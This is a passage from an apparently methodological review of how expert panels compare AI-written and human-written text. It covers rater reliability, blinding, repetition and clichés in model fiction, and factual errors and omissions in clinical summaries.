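If the correlation between two raters is 0.29, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.45, rising to 0.55 with three raters and 0.80 with ten. Three raters are therefore too few to judge a single answer reliably, but they can be enough to compare two writers over many answers, because individual quirks partly cancel out.

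When comparing writers, adding texts usually helps more than adding raters per text. Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller versions of their translation study. With 900 sentence ratings per system, the ranking was more accurate when the ratings covered three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they covered longer stretches of fewer documents. To match the full study's ranking closely, they needed about 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. The Chinese-to-English systems were closer in quality, which probably explains most of the difference.

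The confidence interval for a win rate is simpler to calculate. If a panel prefers the model's letter in 60% of comparisons, with no ties, the 95% interval is roughly 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ number of comparisons).

| Independent comparisons | 95% interval for a 60% win rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |

With 50 comparisons the interval includes 50%, so the letters could be equally good, and with 100 it only just excludes 50%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many comparisons.

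These figures hold only if every comparison involves a new rater and a new pair of letters, which almost never happens. Suppose the 100 comparisons come from five physicians who all read the same 20 pairs. If the model's letter for one patient leaves out a blood test, several of the five will probably vote against it for that reason. With a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same pair, each set of five votes carries about as much information as 2.3 independent votes. The 100 comparisons are then equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 46% and 74%.

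Repeated raters cause the same problem, since a physician who dislikes bullet points will dislike them in all 20 letters. To account for repeated patients and repeated raters, researchers can redraw whole patients and whole raters at random from the data thousands of times and see how much the win rate varies.

Adding raters doesn't make up for having few texts. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 people three stories, two by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, so even with a thousand readers the human baseline would still be a single story.

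### Blinding and its limits

Blinding, as in the hospital example, means removing names and telltale layout and shuffling the order of each pair. Shuffling also helps offset order bias. Wu and Aji found that their experts tended to favour the second of two answers, while the model judges favoured the first.

Raters may still recognise the author from the writing. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports on a study of more than 50,000 AI-written short stories. The stories tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, and ChatGPT overused dream sequences. A physician may likewise recognise a colleague's abbreviations.

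General readers seem to be bad at telling machine writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements on news articles, including articles by six language models, and could not reliably tell the two apart. Expert panels may do better. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites studies in which only English teachers or specially trained raters could tell the difference, and the experience that makes someone a good rater probably also helps them spot a model.

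Researchers can ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each text. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding probably held. Higher accuracy is harder to interpret, since a rater may guess "AI" because a text seemed bad, in which case the guess did not cause the low mark.

Raters may give a text lower marks if they believe a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In five of them, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, labeled as written by either a person or a machine. Readers gave lower ratings when they thought a machine had written the text, whether it was poetry or prose and whether the characters were people, animals or robots. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an older finding that readers considered the same metaphors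 more meaningful when told that a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

The penalty for an AI label may not extend to readers' behaviour. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the same story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered people's ratings of the content, but not the time they spent reading or the money and work they would give to finish the story. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

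If raters can tell which texts the model wrote despite the blinding, their ratings will probably favour the human baseline, and part of the gap will reflect prejudice against the machine rather than the quality of the text.

### The 2026 story experiment

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University separated the effect of an authorship label from the effect of the text in an experiment with 1,682 adults, published in 2026 in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Each participant read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each participant that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

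Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than the human-written ones, but they still favoured stories labelled "human" (Mehrotra, *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, 2026). The AI stories did particularly well with readers who wrongly believed a person had written them (Il Foglio, *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's article *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings*, readers identified the human author only 40% to 52% of the time, and those with experience of AI did better.

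The participants were general readers, so the experiment doesn't show what editors or critics would have thought of the same stories. Unlike most expert studies, it had a great many raters but only three stories from each kind of author. The result is reliable for those six stories, but three different human stories might have changed it.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues used far more texts and got a different result. They collected 100 stories from students and 100 from ChatGPT, and randomly assigned 380 lay readers to a story from one group. Readers found both kinds equally novel and entertaining, but found the ChatGPT stories less absorbing. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT's stories using few personal pronouns.

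## Repetition, generation errors and style

A judgment such as "less absorbing" applies to a whole story and gives the writer little idea of what to fix. For more detail, researchers can instead ask raters to mark the spans of text that contain errors.

### How Scarecrow marked GPT-3's errors

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, applied a marking scheme called Scarecrow to news. They gave models of several sizes, up to GPT-3 from 2020, the first sentence of a news article and had each write the next paragraph. The human text was the article's own continuation.

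Raters marked error spans of ten types in each paragraph, without knowing its source, and explained what was wrong with each span. They were crowd workers, not experts, but each had scored at least 90 out of 100 on a paid training test. Ten workers marked each paragraph because any one worker missed most of the errors.

| Error types | From smaller models to GPT-3 | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, false facts, breaches of common sense | Fewer | Fewest |
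| Grammar, drift from the opening sentence | Little further improvement | Fewer |
| Bad arithmetic | Little further improvement | No clear advantage |
| Redundancy, self-contradiction | More in medium or large models | Fewer |
| Technical jargon, claims the reader would have to look up | Less than in human text | Most |

The last row covers difficulties for the reader, which are not necessarily errors. News articles are full of names, dates and figures that most readers can't confirm from memory.

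To mark repetition, workers highlighted both the repeated words and the passage they repeated. In "the clinic was busy and had many patients", a worker would mark "had many patients" and link it to "busy". Of the words that at least one worker marked as redundant, a second worker also marked 38%, compared with 61% for drift from the opening sentence, 49% for incoherence and 30% for grammar. A single worker found only 35% of the redundant words that the other nine found between them.

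Small models tended to repeat words and phrases. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often but at greater length, restating one idea in slightly different wording. How much it repeated itself depended on its settings. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely next word, it made more errors than a much smaller model. Adding a penalty for words it had already used reduced the errors marked in its text to the level of the human articles.

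That tie was misleading. One of the researchers checked a sample of 160 marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's text were real errors, against 9% on the human text. With equal numbers of marks, GPT-3 would have had about five times as many real errors. One person's check is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that raters looking for errors will mark some that aren't there when the writing is good, which makes the model look closer to the human baseline than it is.

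### Which gaps have shrunk

Grammar and coherence have clearly improved since GPT-3, though the evidence is indirect because later studies used different raters and lists of errors. Claude 3.5's summaries scored higher for coherence than the human ones in *References Matter*. *CraftAlign* (2026), a method for revising AI stories, is based on the premise that models now write fluent and complete stories. The remaining problems it lists are clichés, over-explanation, linear cause-and-effect plots, and stereotyped endings.

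The gap between AI and human text remains in some settings. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) compares AI and human descriptions of what happens on screen, written for blind viewers in Italian and German. The human descriptions had substantially fewer errors and higher ratings in both languages. Errors included ungrammatical wording and English phrasing carried over into Italian or German. When annotators marked the same texts twice, they were fairly consistent on these two error types (kappa of 0.56 to 0.74), but barely more consistent than chance on missing context (0.04).

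For redundancy, there is no comparable evidence of a shrinking gap. Professional writers were still cutting it from models' text in 2024.

### What professional writers change

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, recruited writers with graduate training in creative writing to edit paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eight writers first edited a small batch and named each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs and needed a category outside the seven only ten times.

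| Category | Share of edits | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "Seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Several thoughts run together in one sentence |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | Stating what the reader already knows or could infer |
| Cliché | 17% | A worn-out comparison |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | About 17% together | Ornate wording that says little |

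The category for redundant exposition includes repetition and over-explanation, so there is no separate figure for repetition. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers rated the models' paragraphs about equal in quality. The writers kept finding clichés even though the prompt told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

These figures show what writers dislike in model text, but they don't measure a gap between model and human text. The writers knew that a model had written the paragraphs, and nobody edited the published human paragraphs on which the prompts were based, though an editor would have changed some of those too.

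Other experts agreed that the edits were improvements. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not worked on, without knowing which was which. Writer-edited versions had an average rank of 1.5, where 1 was best, compared with 1.99 for model-edited versions and 2.51 for unedited ones.

Writers agreed more on where the problems were than on what to call them. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the overlap between the passages they changed was 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap. It fell to 0.23 when the category of problem also had to match. One writer called a comparison between some numbers and an unsolvable riddle a cliché, and another called it unnecessary. Both were probably right, so a study that reports clichés and exposition as separate gaps may be dividing the same fault between two categories.

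### What experts mean by slop

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, started from readers' complaints about "slop", a slang term for low-quality text that seems to come from a model. They asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define it. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, seven repetition, seven factual errors, six poor coherence and five too little substance for the length.

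Three professional copy-editors then used a guide based on these replies to mark news articles, some written by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages another had highlighted. But the editors hardly agreed on whether a text as a whole was slop (kappa between −0.12 and 0.11).

The most common label was structure, which covers repetition and formulaic sentences. It applied to 74.5% of texts, and the editors agreed on it less than on any other label, scoring 0.15 on a measure that, unlike kappa, stays reliable when a label is very rare or very common. Agreement on factual problems was 0.75. The 74.5% figure includes both human and model texts, so it does not show whether models repeat themselves more than journalists do.

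The faults that made editors call a text slop depended on the text's purpose. In news articles, they were mainly irrelevance, thin content, bias, poor coherence and the wrong tone. In the short answers, which averaged 55 words, they were factual errors and poor structure.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tracks antithesis in research papers on language technology. Antithesis sets two ideas against each other, as in "this is not a cost but an investment". Two annotators found almost none of the uses from 2019 annoying and about one in ten of those from 2026. Their agreement on which ones were annoying was only about 0.25, where 1 would mean they always picked the same ones. Yet about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them.

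### Repetition within one text

Most of these studies used texts too short to show how repetition builds up. Scarecrow's paragraphs were at most about 145 words long, and the paragraphs that the writers edited in 2024 averaged 205 words.

*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) measured regularity in longer texts by compressing them. Compression software stores a repeated pattern once and then refers back to it, so a repetitive text shrinks more. After roughly 20 sentences, model text became more and more compressible, while the compressibility of human text stayed the same. Compression also picks up repetition that a rater wouldn't mark as a fault, such as the defined terms in a legal contract. Still, the result suggests that a panel should read some texts at full length before concluding that a model doesn't repeat itself.

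Repetition in long texts is also easy to miss, because the repeated passages may be pages apart. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that model judges often overlook it when they score a whole report at once. To address this, its method has the judge compare every pair of paragraphs and score each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no redundancy, then averages the scores.

An average score over all pairs of paragraphs can also obscure repetition. A report of 40 paragraphs has 780 pairs, so if one paragraph is an exact copy of another and nothing else overlaps, the average is still 3.995 out of 4. A list of the worst-scoring pairs would be more useful, and an expert panel could read those instead of comparing all 780.

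### Repetition across many texts

A rater who reads only one story about a man named Elias in a lighthouse has no reason to mark it down for repetition. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports on 20,000 stories by four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of the same 11 words, which include characters' names, places and professions, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. These words were far more common in the stories than in contemporary English literature.

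The Allen Institute's model must have greatly amplified a preference for these stories that was rare in its training examples. Its training data are public, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories (3.9%) in the later stage of training contained one of the 11 words.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes sameness among one model's texts from sameness between different models. The writers' editing study found both. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the model paragraphs, and phrases such as "a sense of" and "the weight of" were common to all three models but rare or absent in the published paragraphs.

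Model-written stories resemble one another in plot as well as phrasing. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) had people and three automatic methods judge how similar stories were. Stories by ten models resembled one another more than human stories from an online forum did. The strongest models tended towards a generic story that was close to many individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety of the human stories as a group. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor making their word choice more random solved the problem.

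Raters need to see several texts by the same writer to detect repetition across them. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), experts took five continuations that one Chinese model wrote for the same novel and split each into setting, characters and plot, so that software could compare the parts. The fictional hospital could more simply give each physician ten letters by the model and ten by one colleague, then ask which set is more repetitive. Some sameness would be welcome in the letters, since family doctors like to find the medication list in the same place. In fiction it is a serious fault, and a win rate based on single stories does not measure it.

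### Fiction against *The New Yorker*

Early comparisons of single stories found a wide gap between human and model writing, even without counting sameness across stories. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a psychological measure of human creativity, into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, with help from eight creative writing experts. Ten other experts, including lecturers and literary agents, answered the questions for 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by models from 2022 and 2023, without knowing who or what had written each one.

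| Share of "yes" answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable and coherent | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Narrative ending | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Originality in form | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0.41 |
| Meaning below the surface | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 |
| All 14 questions | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% | 0.41 |

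Models did especially badly on subtext, one of the two questions on which experts agreed most. This fits the later complaints about unnecessary exposition, since a story that explains everything leaves the reader nothing to work out.

Part of the gap comes from the study's design. *New Yorker* stories are among the best that professionals publish, and they have been edited. The models started from a one-sentence plot summary. Their first drafts were too short, so the researchers had them expand the drafts, in up to 20 rounds, to match the length of the human story, which probably didn't help the pacing. The models are also now several generations old.

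### Before and after training on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the author-imitation study mentioned in the comparison of expert and lay readers. In it, 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and models received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no deadline.

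The same 28 writers then compared a human passage with a model passage, both unlabeled, and never judged their own work. They chose which was better written and, separately, which was closer to the author's style. A group of 516 general readers with college degrees did the same.

For the second part, the researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages, and trained the copy to write each passage from a description of its content. They left out the original passages on which the test was based.

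The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If the model's passage wins 74 comparisons in 100, its odds are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the human passage's odds are 26 to 74, or 0.35. The odds ratio is then about 8, although readers chose the model's passage only about three times as often. The table converts the ratios into win rates for the model. Readers had to choose one passage, so there were no ties.

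| Readers and question | Models with a prompt only | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers modestly preferred the fine-tuned model on quality, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 63%. They also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, with a kappa on quality after fine-tuning of 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the general readers. General readers preferred the models' prose even before fine-tuning, much like the readers in the 2026 story experiment.

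Fine-tuning also removed the features by which software recognises model text. One detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly the detector flagged a passage, the less trained writers liked it. The density of clichés explained 16.4% of that link, and the three measured stylistic features together explained 25.4%, leaving most of it unexplained.

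### Ability or default style

The trained writers' change of preference suggests that much of the weakness in the prompted passages came from GPT-4o's default style. The model could already produce prose that trained writers liked, and getting it to do so cost a median of $81 per author for training and generation. Imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on, although more text should have helped if the model had been learning to write from scratch.

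A default can come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared very short stories from successive stages of training and found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. This fits how similar the lighthouse stories are, though predictable wording is a different fault from repeated plots.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage over the human writers. They had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from their own reading. The models' lead was much larger on style than on quality, as one would expect if part of it came from greater exposure to the author's work. A fairer test of ability would be to fine-tune a model on good prose in general and have it write something original.

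The default can also be hard to change. The 2024 models kept writing clichés when told not to, and D K and Hatzel's models kept writing similar stories. A hospital or publisher that uses a standard chatbot gets the default, so the gap before fine-tuning is still the one that matters there.

The fine-tuning result covers 30 model passages, one for each author. It cannot show whether a fine-tuned model would write the same passage repeatedly, or whether it could sustain a plot through a whole story, which the older models did badly. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports expert-level writing after fine-tuning on high-quality books. Tuhin Chakrabarty is an author of all four studies from 2023 to 2025 in which professional writers, editors or other experts judged style and fiction, so tests by another team would be valuable.

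### Current models in 2026

No expert panel seems to have scored repetition as a separate criterion for both current models and a human baseline. The business experts in *EuroExec* rated communication, which would only partly reflect repetition. The large 2026 studies of repeated stories count words or judge similarity, but do not include expert ratings of how much the repetition harms the writing.

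One historian's reading suggests what such a panel might find. Poy (2026), in *A small experiment in academic writing*, asked Gemini Flash-Lite, a very cheap model, for 1,500 words on how historians have written about Argentine labour before 1930. The text had no glaring errors, but it kept listing things in threes, attached an intensifying adjective to nearly every noun and credited opinions to unnamed "scholars". Poy noticed that most of its sentences would still work with Chile or Italy in place of Argentina. An expert who applies that test to a single text can suspect that others will repeat the same sentences.

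Poy also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, with instructions to research the subject first and avoid typical AI filler. The model collected 22 PDFs and recorded the passage behind each claim before writing. Poy expected readers to recognise the Gemini text as AI-written within seconds and was more curious about their reaction to the Claude text. He knew which model had written each text. He also changed the model, the prompt and the research time together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

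## Factual consistency and omissions

Raters can spot clichés and repeated paragraphs from the text alone, but to find false claims and omissions they have to compare it with the source. For a discharge letter, the source can be a week of ward notes.

### Checking a text claim by claim

In the most thorough check, the rater splits the text into claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own, and compares each one with the source. The rater labels a claim supported if it matches the source, contradicted if it conflicts with the source, and unverifiable if the source doesn't address it. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which concerns newborns in intensive care, counts an error as a contradiction only if the chart and the summary cover the same item and conflict. Invented claims are often called hallucinations.

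Omissions need a second check, from the source to the text. The rater lists the facts in the source that the text has to contain, then looks for each one in the text. It is safer to write this list before reading any of the texts, because a fluent letter can make whatever it leaves out seem unimportant.

The two checks can favour different texts. Suppose two letters report on the hospital stay of the patient with damaged kidneys, and her notes contain six facts that her family doctor needs: ibuprofen caused the injury, an ultrasound scan was normal, she must stop ibuprofen, she should take paracetamol, she should pause her blood-pressure drug ramipril, and she needs a kidney blood test in a week.

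Letter A: "Ibuprofen injured this patient's kidneys. She should stop it and take paracetamol."

Letter B reads, "Ibuprofen injured this patient's kidneys, but a scan was normal. She should stop it, take paracetamol, pause ramipril and have a kidney blood test in a week. She spent four days in hospital, and her daughter will help with her tablets."

According to the notes she spent six days in hospital, and they do not mention a daughter.

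| Letter | Claims the notes support | Precision | Required facts included | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 100% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| B | 6 of 8 | 75% | 6 of 6 | 100% |

Precision is the share of a text's claims that the source supports, and coverage is the share of required facts that the text includes. Letter A has higher precision, but letter B is much more useful to the family doctor because its wrong length of stay does little harm, while letter A leaves the patient on ramipril with no blood test planned. If letter B's false claim had been a dose, letter A might have been safer. Raters in clinical studies are therefore often asked how much harm each error could do.

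The result also depends on the size of the units. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) scores factual consistency as the share of a summary's sentences without a factual error. Letter B scores 67% because both of its bad claims are in one of its three sentences. If they had been in different sentences, it would have scored 33%.

Checking smaller units can also cause problems. One of the automatic scorers that Lee and colleagues tested splits a text into single facts before checking them. Its scores had almost no correlation with people's scores on any of nine kinds of text (between -0.13 and 0.10). The researchers attribute this to overlapping or wrong facts produced by the splitting.

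### Short summaries in 2023

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) tested how well eight models summarise radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. The team adapted the models by training them further on such texts or by putting similar examples in their prompts. Ten physicians then compared summaries by the best adapted model, GPT-4, with summaries by medical experts for completeness, correctness and conciseness. They judged the two equivalent in 45% of cases, the model's better in 36% and the expert's better in 19%.

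The tasks were short, which probably helped the model, since there is little to overlook in a paragraph. The findings in a chest X-ray report averaged 52 to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each patient's question had to be condensed into one question of at most fifteen words. The conversations were the longest texts, at about 1,500 tokens.

The human summaries came with the public datasets. Physicians had written the radiology summaries during routine work, without knowing they would be compared with a model's. A model had drafted the notes on conversations before scribes and physicians corrected them, so those notes were not purely human. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could condense a short clinical text in 2023, but a discharge summary is a much harder test.

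### Whole hospital stays

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo with summaries by physicians for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. The model worked from all the notes on each patient's stay. Twenty-two attending physicians took part without knowing whether the model or a physician had written each summary. Two hospital physicians checked each pair of summaries against the notes for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and a third person merged their lists so that no error was counted twice.

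Zhu and colleagues used the same three types of error for their records of poisoned patients, so the results fit in one table. The figures are average errors per text.

| Error | San Francisco physicians | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians of poisoned patients | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Omission | 0.86 | 1.75 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
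| Hallucination | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| All | 1.82 | 2.91 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |

All three models made more errors than the physicians, and omissions accounted for about four fifths of the difference for each model. None of the models invented more than the physicians. The pattern was the same for GPT-4 Turbo and the models from November 2025, although the two hospitals' figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and raters differed.

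Despite the model's extra errors, the San Francisco reviewers rated the two sets of summaries about equal in overall quality (3.67 out of 5 for the model's and 3.77 for the physicians') and had no clear preference. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13).

The reviewers also rated potential harm from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience and 4 means possible permanent harm. Individual errors were about equally harmful in both kinds of summary, averaging 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians. But the model made more errors, and its summaries averaged 0.84 for overall harm, compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both averages are low, but eleven individual errors scored 4 or more, six by the model and five by physicians. Ten of the eleven were omissions.

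The comparison may overstate how well GPT-4 Turbo performs, because the team excluded patients who had moved between specialties and stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. Longer and more complicated stays contain more information that a writer could omit.

The poisoning study is weaker evidence because several of its test statistics do not match its averages, and the value reported for omissions is identical to the one for total quality scores. It also reports no significant difference in overall harm (P = .38), but its averages of 0.45 for physicians, 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and 0.82 for DeepSeek, with their standard deviations, imply a clearly significant one.

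Hartman and colleagues found a different pattern with the older Llama-2, whose handoff notes trailed the physicians' by 0.38 points on correctness but only 0.16 on completeness. With GPT-4o in Groningen, there was a gap on completeness but none on correctness. As models improved, factual errors may have largely disappeared before omissions did, though these studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

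### Why physicians seem to hallucinate

Some of the hallucinations the table attributes to physicians may be details they learned at the bedside but never entered in the notes. The San Francisco researchers raise this possibility but do not rule out ordinary human error.

Some of the errors are certainly real. Physicians in the poisoning study recorded blood-pressure drugs that the patient never received, and a copying mistake turned fluid around the lungs into fluid around the heart. DeepSeek attributed a scratch on a depressed patient's arm to a skin condition that was not in the notes, which could lead the next doctor to overlook self-harm.

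Human-written baseline texts can lose marks when their writers add knowledge that is not in the source. One remedy is to ask the writer where each unverifiable claim came from. If that is impossible, researchers can report contradicted and unverifiable claims separately, since a writer's extra knowledge explains only the unverifiable ones.

Raters also agree less on what is missing than on what is wrong. For GPT-4o's letters, Mehri and colleagues report agreement of 0.93 on correctness and 0.74 on completeness, where 1 is perfect. Two clinicians can look up the same dose, but they may disagree about what a family doctor needs to know.

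### Ten headache specialists

A summary of medical research is harder to check, because the writer also chooses the sources. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), Lozano, Ihara and colleagues recruited ten specialists from academic headache centres in the United States and Canada. The specialists averaged 21.9 years' experience, and each had published at least three reviews. Each wrote 200 to 300 words with references on one clinical question, such as the treatment options for cluster headache. They were not allowed to use ChatGPT or similar tools, but could use Grammarly to check grammar.

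GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and one of Anthropic's Sonnet models answered the same ten questions. Each followed a fixed series of steps, writing a search query for PubMed (a database of medical papers), fetching abstracts, discarding irrelevant ones, summarizing the rest and combining the summaries into an answer. A headache specialist had helped tune the prompts on three other questions.

Each specialist then rated all four summaries for each of five questions that someone else had answered, without knowing who had written which summary. This produced 50 ratings per writer, and the rating took over 120 hours in total. Scores for correctness, completeness and conciseness each started at 10 and dropped by a point for every flaw. Raters also scored each summary's usefulness from 1 to 10, chose a favourite and guessed which summary a person had written.

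| Criterion | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Raters chose the specialists' summary as their favourite in 26 of 50 ratings (52%), compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four. They correctly identified the human text in 32 of 50 (64%), so some of the preference may come from recognizing a colleague's writing.

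The specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on all four criteria and higher than Llama on all but correctness. They did not differ significantly from Sonnet on any criterion, but there were only ten human summaries, and the 0.80 gap on usefulness was close to significant (P = .057).

Sonnet and the specialists scored almost the same on correctness but lost points for different mistakes. Sonnet lost 0.88 points per summary, 0.30 of them for fabricated content and none for fabricated references, which leaves 0.58 for misreading the papers it cited. The specialists lost 0.86 points, only 0.18 of them for misreading, so the other 0.68 must have been for content or references that raters considered fabricated. Experienced specialists seem unlikely to have made things up more often than Sonnet did. Some of them gave clinical opinions without a reference, which a strict rater may have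 marked as unsupported, though other raters praised such opinions in their comments. Physicians who know more than the notes contain may have the same problem.

The gap between the specialists and Sonnet was largest for usefulness. The raters' comments suggest this was because they wanted doses, the landmark trials, and an interpretation of the evidence for someone treating a patient. A model that reads only abstracts will miss details that appear in the body of a paper. But the specialists sometimes left out useful details too. One rater correctly identified the human summary but found GPT-4o's more useful because it gave dosing ranges. The specialists also left out the word "oxygen" in advice on inhaling "100%".

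The three models wrote these summaries in early 2025 and were several generations old when the study appeared in June 2026. Lozano and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do better. The gap with GPT-4o and Llama is therefore weak evidence of how current models perform.

### The errors that remain in stronger models

Lee and colleagues remark that errors by the strongest models of their time, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, were "subtle and less common". They observed this while designing the benchmark and did not measure it, but some of their results support it.

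Nine models summarized 225 texts, from booking conversations to long government reports. Crowd workers checked every sentence for factual errors. To measure completeness, models drafted 2,673 key facts, the workers kept 2,509 of them, and other workers checked whether the summaries included each one. The commercial models made fewer errors that conflicted with the source, such as a wrong name, so added information probably made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

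Claude 2.1 had the highest share of correct sentences, 97.4%, but included only 50.4% of the key facts. GPT-4 Turbo had 96.8% correct sentences and included 66.3% of the key facts. Ranking the two on factual consistency alone would favor the model that omitted more key facts. Claude 2.1's narrow lead in correct sentences is also somewhat doubtful, because the workers saw Claude 2.1's own verdict on each sentence while they checked it.

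*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) counts errors by type in short texts that models generated from data such as hockey results, weather forecasts and phone specifications. A model judge, GPT-5.1, marked each error. The table gives the average number per text for three sizes of Qwen3, an open model, and for GPT-4.1, from 2025.

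| Model | Contradicts the data | Not in the data | Misleading | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Contradictions fell by a factor of eleven from the smallest model to GPT-4.1, while the frequency of claims that were not in the data hardly changed. As a result, these claims rose from 23% of errors to 69%. They take longer to check than contradictions because a rater has to search the whole source to establish that nothing supports a claim, but can stop at the first line that contradicts one.

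Misleading claims are even harder to identify. The judge's instructions give the example of a text saying that a woman "used to be" an actor, when the data give her occupation and date of birth and no sign that she has stopped acting or died. Three of the researchers marked 240 texts by hand. Their agreement on the number of errors in a text was 0.55 for contradictions, 0.53 for claims not in the data and 0.03 for misleading claims, so counts of misleading claims are very unreliable.

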